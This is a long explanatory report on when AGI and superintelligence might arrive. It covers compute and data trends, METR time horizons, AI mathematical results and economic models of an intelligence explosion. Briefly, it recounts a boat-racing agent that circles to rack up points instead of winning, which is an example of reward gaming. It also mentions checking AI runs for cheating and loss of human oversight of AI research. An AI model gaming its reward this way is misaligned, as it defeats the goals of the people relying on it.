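# When AGI and superintelligence might arrive, and whether an aligned superintelligence could solve climate change, pandemics and inequality

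## What are AGI and superintelligence, and what is claimed about them?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most or all mental work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks. The largest AI companies want to build AGI, and some now name superintelligence as their goal. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of how the next few years might go, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Part of the appeal is the hope that a superintelligence with the right goals would solve problems that people have not, such as climate change, pandemics and inequality. That hope rests on several claims, and one can accept some of them and reject others.

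### The terms, and which of these things exist

Narrow AI does one kind of task. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives playing Go and reading mammograms as examples, and contrasts work on narrow AI with the smaller effort at that time to build general intelligence. Narrow AI has existed for decades, and some of it far outperforms people at its task. A Go program that beats every human player is still not a superintelligence, because it can only play Go.

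The leading models of December 2026 are not narrow in this sense. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes software and answers questions on most subjects, and in November 2026 it worked with the mathematician Levent Alpöge on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers.

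Whether such a model counts as AGI depends on the definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, list eight in use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on "most economically valuable work". Another definition requires the mental range of a well-educated adult, and its proponents scored GPT-4 at 27% of the way there and GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 57%. A third requires AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is debatable whether today's models meet the loosest of these definitions. AGI does not exist under a strict definition that requires AI to surpass top experts at virtually all mental tasks, and in November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, were still forecasting its arrival.

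No superintelligence exists today by any usual definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the term, used it to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Such a system could, for example, run a drug company's laboratories, argue its patent cases and redesign its factories, each far better than the best human specialist.

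AI is aligned when its goals and conduct fit what people intend or value, though writers disagree about which people and which values. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a misaligned system whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to steer in circles and collect points forever instead of trying to win the race. Current models are partly aligned, since they do what their developers intend much of the time. That alignment may not hold in far more capable systems, and Lifland and colleagues judge that companies are not on track to align even an AI able to take over AI research.

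### Why one might lead to the other

The idea that human-level machines would soon lead to far more capable ones is older than the AI industry. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His condition, an early statement of the alignment problem, was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

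Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. The missed date is not evidence against his argument about what such a machine could do, though it is a good reason to judge that argument separately from his prediction of when it would be built.

Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone, and so leaves open how AI gets from human level to that point. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing stretch. He distinguished AI at human level, AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent person) and AI++ (as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse). His argument has three premises:

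1. There will be AI before long, unless something defeats it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something defeats it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something defeats it.

If all three are true, AI++ will come, again unless something prevents it. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, so nothing in principle stops people from producing it deliberately. His case for the second depends on how engineers reach human-level AI. If their method can be improved with further work, for example by adding computing power, they can use it to go past human level. Otherwise, the resulting AI can still help them look for a better method.

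Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without this thesis, AI could keep improving AI without causing an intelligence explosion. If each generation designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability reaches 2.6 times the starting level after ten generations and 117 times after fifty. If returns diminish instead, so that the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, every generation still improves on the last, but capability never rises above about 1.2 times the starting level.

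Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the argument, holds that Chalmers gives too little reason to believe in proportionality. Bales and colleagues find neither side fully convincing. They doubt, for one thing, that intelligence is a quantity one can sensibly multiply. But they point out that proportionality has to hold only for enough improvements to reach AI++, and that the gains could come slowly and through human engineers.

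In Bostrom's version, the speed of progress depends on the effort and skill that go into improving AI, which he calls optimisation power, and on how hard AI is to improve further, which he calls recalcitrance. Progress is fast when optimisation power is large relative to recalcitrance. He expects a turning point once AI itself supplies most of the effort, because each gain in capability then adds to the effort behind the next. This makes a philosophical question partly empirical, since researchers can try to measure how much of the work AI does and how fast new ideas are getting harder to find.

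Chalmers says that disasters, resource shortages or a lack of will could stop the sequence. By a lack of will, he means that people or AI systems decline to continue it or someone actively prevents it. Bales and colleagues think a lack of will is unlikely to last while companies and armed forces compete, unless an international body can enforce a halt. These arguments don't establish that superintelligence will arrive soon. Replying to his critics, Chalmers (2012) described his original claim as one about superintelligence "within centuries".

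### Finer milestones

The term "human level" is imprecise, because an AI might write all of a company's software and still be poor at choosing which experiments to run. For that reason, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, largely dropped the term AGI in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a numerical model of AI progress, and defined narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later restated the first milestone as a choice that a company would face, and the November update did the same for AI researchers.

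| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's computing power, it is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI | It chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff whose every member matches the top researcher |
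| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks | Its lead over the best person is twice the best person's lead over the median professional |

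The tests are imaginary, so nobody can run them, but they make disagreements easier to locate. An automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher are specialists in the work of AI companies and would not need to know any medicine or law. Top-expert-dominating AI is the general milestone, and the group calls it "AGI" in the charts of its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. When these forecasters give a date for AGI, they therefore mean something more demanding than AI that can do "most economically valuable work".

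Forecasts also differ in which event they describe. Sarma and colleagues separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably changes society. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, adds the time until humans are functionally out of the loop in AI research and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. For climate change, pandemics and inequality, the event that matters is change in the world, such as lower emissions, rather than the existence of a superintelligence in a company's data centre.

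### How wording moves the date

The clearest evidence that definitions matter comes from a survey now mainly of historical interest. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. They asked some when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. They then fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

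For every task, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. For every occupation, it reached 50% in 2116.

The two dates are 69 years apart, though the questions describe nearly the same thing. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the difference. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made respondents more cautious. Only the task question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Sarma and colleagues make that last mistake when they describe the 2116 figure as one that requires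 economic deployment.

The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Given these differences and the 15% response rate, neither 2047 nor 2116 can fairly be called the date that experts expect.

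Parts of the survey are now out of date. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. OpenAI released a solution to one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed two months later. Such a large miss does not show that the other forecasts were equally wrong, but it makes the 2023 answers a poor guide to what informed people think now. Newer panels exist, such as the one surveyed from April 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

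### The claim in five steps

With the terms fixed, the large claim about AI and the world's problems comes apart as follows:

1. People can build AGI.
2. They will build it soon.
3. AGI will lead to superintelligence.
4. People can align that superintelligence.
5. An aligned superintelligence would solve climate change, pandemics and inequality.

Company leaders usually state the end of this chain in general terms. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that the company is aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" and the "glorious future". Kokotajlo and colleagues took these words as a prompt for their scenario. A glorious future presumably includes a stable climate and fewer epidemics, but the phrase doesn't specify which problems superintelligence would solve or how. The fifth step is a more specific version of the promise, so it is easier to test.

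The whole chain may look unlikely even if each step looks likely by itself. If someone gives each step an 80% chance, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With a 90% chance for each step, it is about 59%, and with 95%, about 77%.

This multiplication is correct only if each probability is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have come true. For example, a forecaster might think that alignment has an 80% chance of success if AGI takes decades to arrive, but a 50% chance if it arrives within a few years and leaves little time for research. Because the chain includes early arrival, the forecaster should use 50%, which lowers the total from 33% to about 20%. Assuming the earlier steps can also raise a probability. If superintelligence already exists, AI has proved very good at research, so the forecaster should be more hopeful about new vaccines than they would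 be today.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task already existed, and then to estimate how likely it was that AI would become vastly better than people. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. So the probability of even the third step depends on how much time is allowed for it.

A late superintelligence could still bring the benefits, so someone who cares only whether they ever arrive can leave out the second step. The other four steps, at 80% each, give a 41% chance. Timing matters more for harms that build up in the meantime, such as a warming climate or a pandemic that starts next year. The fifth step combines three predictions. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be only 51%. A person who gives the combination 80% must therefore be considerably more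 confident about each problem, or must think that success with one makes success with the others likely.

The 33% is only the chance that the world solves these problems by this particular route. Governments, ordinary science and narrow AI could make progress on all three even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

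## What would it take to get from today's AI to AGI?

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large share of what people have written. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Whether people can build AGI depends on how much more capable this method can make AI systems, and on whether it leaves out something that general intelligence needs.

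### The inputs

Developers have increased the computing power used for their largest training runs about fourfold a year. Sevilla and colleagues (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that a company could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, some 10,000 times larger than the one behind GPT-4. They expected electricity and chips to run short first.

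Chip sales are still growing quickly. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, according to the news agency Xinhua. Memory is in shorter supply, and the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of the available capacity, as Android Authority reported in December. New chip factories take years to build, and most of the advanced ones are in Taiwan, so a war there could halt growth immediately. Rental prices also suggest that chips are scarce. The price of renting a given chip used to fall by about 30% a year, but it rose 30% in four months in early 2026, according to Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

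The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That is growth of about 15% a year, far slower than the growth in training runs, because chips become more efficient and the largest runs use only a small part of the total. The difficulty is getting enough power to individual sites. A single training site may need several gigawatts, and connecting it to the grid can take longer than building it. The agency thought such delays threatened about a fifth of planned data centre projects.

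Customers increasingly pay for all of this. By Todd's count, which leaves out Google, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth has slowed since then. Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. That is still 4.7-fold a year. But Anthropic also disclosed in the filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. If growth slows much further, investors may decline to pay for the next round of data centres. Of the possible halts to progress before 2030, this one could come most suddenly.

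Text is the input closest to running out. Developers have more than doubled the size of their training datasets each year. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Practice in training environments can partly replace text. In these environments, a model works on a simulated task and a program checks the result, so nobody has to write out the answer beforehand. Companies rarely disclose how many environments they use, so it is hard to say how fast that number is growing.

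Practice of this kind may have given progress a temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons* argues that recent gains will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of all computing power. If the computing power used for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share multiplies by 2.5 each year and approaches 100% after five years. From then on, it can grow no faster than the total.

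Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Combined with the fourfold annual growth in the computing power used for training runs, this means effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. Four more years at this rate would multiply it by about 16,000. Algorithmic progress could slow if good ideas become harder to find, or if researchers lack the computing power to test them. It could also speed up if AI does more of the research.

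### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

None of these figures shows how close AI is to doing what people do. The best-known attempt to measure that comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, where a team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade.
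2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates, often from experts.
3. It gives the AI model tools, runs it six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

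The curve gives the model's chance of success as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but one hour at 80%. Those two numbers make β about 0.53, a shallow slope. The curve implies that the model would fail about one in eleven tasks that take a person ten minutes.

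A 14-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 14 hours, though people often misread it as the time the model can work alone. The model usually finishes much faster. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee would need less time. Success near the horizon also depends on the task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length METR found that it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

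In early 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The latest results are in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* had sketched a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, but the November figure shows no sign of one.

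The full title of the update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that models have outgrown the tests. METR warned in May that its older set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a best estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were that long, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long a human would take, so small choices in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) reported in a March note that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which may be why Cotra's figure is lower than Todd's.

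The new suite contains much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the open-ended ones are hard to grade. A program can check whether code runs, but people have to judge whether a research plan is good, and they may disagree or not know for months. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

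The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked, but this matters less for recent models, whose horizons are well past that range.

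### Combining many tests

Time horizons mostly cover software. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* draws on a wider range of benchmarks, 37 as of spring 2026. It puts models on a single scale by assuming that every benchmark has a difficulty and every model a capability, and that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch then finds the values that best fit all the results at once, so it can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they took few of the same tests. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version that gives better estimates of the uncertainty.

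Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was 5 points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, scores 130.

The index is good for spotting changes in the pace of progress, and it shows no plateau. It is much less useful for measuring how far AI is from AGI, because no score corresponds to AGI. A model can also set a record while lacking an ability that few of the index's benchmarks test.

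### What the mathematics shows

AI's most striking results of 2026 were in mathematics. Besides the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, AI settled questions in fields with little in common. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof implies that, for many optimization problems, it is in general infeasible to approximate the best answer even slightly better than standard methods do, unless P equals NP. In December, Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by an internal model, that answers the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

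Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argued that AI's mathematical results of the preceding months were less novel than they looked. That may be true of some of the summer's results, but it is hard to defend for the Unique Games proof, which appeared afterwards. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

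The results span number theory, complexity theory and analysis, so they are strong evidence of range within mathematics, but they are weaker evidence of range beyond it. Mathematics suits the training method unusually well because its questions are precise and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. A model can therefore practise on millions of problems and learn from every failure, which few jobs allow.

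### What AI still does less well

People get better at a job by doing it, but a language model's internal connections normally stay fixed once training ends, so it carries lessons from one task to the next only through notes or a record of earlier work. METR's tasks hardly test learning on the job, because they are self-contained by design. The nearest thing to a test is how models perform on work that requires inside knowledge of an organisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's models did worse on tasks its own employees had set than on METR's original suite.

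Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated how much worse models do on real work than their benchmark scores predict. He compared OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work with the horizon predicted from the same models' scores on the Epoch index. The prediction was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for similar data from Google. His figures put OpenAI's real-work horizon at about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which greatly shortens its measured horizon even if the model is no less capable. But impossible tasks would have to be common to explain a gap of that size, and missing context is a likely cause of much of the rest.

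Long tasks with vague instructions remain unreliable for similar reasons. OpenAI's November figures also show that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). GPT-6.2 completes about 16% of the tasks in Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal assignments. GPT-5.4 completed none in March.

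The evidence on judging which research matters is less consistent. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, though they rated the best recent attempts "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, but these results show no sign of the steady improvement seen in coding. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, some of which would take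 a skilled researcher several days. It added that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

AI is further behind at physical work. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots attempt 50 household chores in a simulated home. The winning team in late 2025 scored 26%, including credit for partly finished chores. That result is a year old, which is a long time in this field. Clumsy robots would not by themselves rule out AGI, which is defined here by mental work. They matter more for what AGI could do, since somebody still has to build power lines and run laboratory experiments.

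### Are language models enough?

Some critics think these weaknesses reveal a flaw in the whole approach. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI. He says that "many, many key technical innovations" are missing and that scaling language models "won't be nearly enough" (Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*). He thinks people who say models will invent the missing pieces themselves are avoiding the technical details. He points out that many of AI's greatest successes, such as game-playing programs and self-driving cars, relied little on language models.

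Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about the physical world and because predicting words is a poor basis for planning. He has also argued that their errors must accumulate. If each step of an answer has a 1% chance of going wrong, a hundred-step answer has a 37% chance of being entirely right, and a thousand-step answer has a chance of less than one in 20,000. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops world models, systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next.

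The usual reply is that language models have already passed many of the limits predicted for them. In 2022 LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Models answered such questions correctly within about a year. Forecasts that expected steady progress have also been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By November the best time horizon was about a working week.

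Results from 2025 and 2026 refute the stronger sceptical claims. Language models can produce first-rate new mathematics. They can also finish a week's worth of programming, which would be impossible if their errors accumulated as the formula predicts. The formula assumes that a model never detects a mistake, but current models test their work and fix it. Progress also continued in 2025, although people who thought pretraining was reaching its limits had expected it to stall.

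The narrower claim that predicting text alone would not be enough could still be true. Developers never tested it, because they added reinforcement learning, tools and long chains of reasoning. Much of the recent progress came from those additions, which Newport could fairly count as innovations. His own claim is hard to refute because he names no task that a scaled-up language model will always fail.

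People still disagree about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, thinks critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He points to rising Harvey LAB scores and to growing agreement between models and experts on the quality of philosophical arguments, and he estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. His view fits the legal work better than the *TASTE* results, where newer models did no better. A reader of Todd's earlier article also objected that mastering tasks lasting several weeks does not make a junior programmer ready to lead a project that takes years.

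Learning on the job may be the harder gap to close, because it could require a new way of learning rather than more practice. Todd thinks AI could soon help find a more efficient learning algorithm, because the results can probably be checked. Researchers can measure whether an algorithm learns faster on a small model. But testing whether it still works at full scale takes a large, expensive training run, and people currently decide which ideas to test this way.

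## How could AGI lead to superintelligence?

Improving AI is mental work, such as thinking of a better learning algorithm, choosing an experiment to test it and working out why a training run failed. AGI could do this work, so a company that had it would gain a large new research staff. That staff would produce better AI, which would make the staff larger or more skilled, and the next improvement might come sooner. If this feedback loop ran fast, it would be the intelligence explosion Good described.

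Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large an AI research workforce might be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher one working day. At that rate, AI could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than current models and that no computing power is set aside for customers.

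The AI that starts the loop does not have to be AGI. Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because the research happens almost entirely on computers, often has clear measures of success and would give a company a large advantage over its rivals. The companies also have better data on their own work than on anyone else's. In that case, an AI specialized in AI research would start the loop, and AGI would be one of its results.

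### Software, chip design and chip production

Better AI can come from better software, better chips or more chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats each as a separate feedback loop.

The software loop includes improvements to algorithms, training data and the code that runs experiments. It is the fastest loop because a company can use an improved model for research almost as soon as the model is ready. The largest training runs can take three months or more, but some improvements, such as better tools or further reinforcement learning, do not require a new run of that size.

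Better chip designs take longer to help because the chips must first be manufactured. AI might produce a better design in days, but a factory then needs months to make the first chips, and the company must install many of them before its research speeds up noticeably. Increasing chip production is slower still. Once existing factories run at full capacity, further growth requires new factories, specialised machines for them and more electricity, all of which take years to add.

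The two hardware loops could still matter a great deal because they supply the computing power that the software loop may run short of. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop through the economy, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. A singularity here is a date at which the equations give an infinite value. Real quantities can't become infinite, so the result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

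Most of the dispute is about whether the software loop could accelerate on its own, because that could happen within months on existing chips.

### When the software loop accelerates

Let S be the level of software, measured by how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. A standard model from the economics of innovation then gives two equations:

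growth rate of S ∝ R^λ · S^(−β)

R = E^α · L^(1−α)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the other symbols have these meanings:

- R is the total research input.
- E is the computing power available for experiments.
- L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- α, between 0 and 1, is how much research depends on computing power. If α is 0.4, then 1% more computing power raises R by 0.4%, and 1% more labour raises it by 0.6%.
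- λ is how strongly progress responds to research input. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the growth rate. A lower value means that some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work, and a higher value means that they help each other more than they duplicate.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that a given research input can produce.

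While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L grows in proportion to S, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If E stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ(1−α)−β). That rate rises only if λ(1−α) is greater than β. It stays constant if the two are equal and falls if λ(1−α) is smaller.

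Dividing by β turns the condition into (λ/β)(1−α) > 1. Suppose λ/β is 1.2. If research needs no computing power for experiments, α is 0, so the left-hand side is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If α is 0.4, the left-hand side is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 and progress slows. Progress accelerates only when α is below 1/6, so at this value of λ/β even a modest dependence on experiments is enough to prevent an explosion.

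Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress could accelerate, using averages of published estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and ignoring computing power. Each doubling of S then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. With the same numbers and α = 0.4, each doubling takes about an eighth longer than the last, and nine take more than five and a half years.

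### Estimates of the returns to research

The best-known evidence on β comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared research input with results in fields including computer chips, farming and medicine, and found that steady progress takes ever more research. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as much research by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s.

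For chips, this supports the case for an intelligence explosion, although people often cite it as an argument against one. Density doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives a λ/β of about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by spending, which includes equipment, so the figure for labour alone would be lower.

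Ramez Naam pointed out in 2010 that Intel used its own chips to design better ones, a clear case of self-improvement, yet its growth slowed instead of exploding. Vinding quotes him with approval in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* According to the model, growth didn't explode because faster chips made Intel's existing engineers more productive at some tasks but didn't give it more engineers, so the rest of the work still depended on people it had to hire. The loop closes fully only when the product can replace the researchers. This doesn't answer Vinding's other objection, that a million times as many programmers would soon run into shortages of hardware and energy.

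In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed ways of estimating the returns for software. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) read those results as showing that returns above the threshold are possible, though the evidence is imperfect and differs between kinds of software. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) gave central estimates of λ/β from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but in two of the three the 90% interval extends below 1.

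These numbers could be too high or too low. Computing power grew very quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimated returns too high. But most estimates cover only pretraining and miss the gains from reinforcement learning and better tools. Ho and Whitfill also had to use the number of people publishing in a field as a stand-in for research labour, which is a crude measure, especially for companies that publish little of their work.

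### Can more researchers make up for scarce computing power?

The value of α matters as much as the returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, α should equal the share spent on computing power. By one estimate it cites, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would put α near two-thirds. Ho and Whitfill use a similar value. The table gives (λ/β)(1−α) for the lowest and highest of their central estimates. Growth accelerates only where the result is above 1.

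| Dependence on computing power (α) | λ/β = 1.2 | λ/β = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

With α at two-thirds, the software loop does not accelerate by itself at either value. But the equation for R assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, σ, is 1, and the true value could be higher or lower. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, based on how much the mix of the two shifts when their relative price changes.

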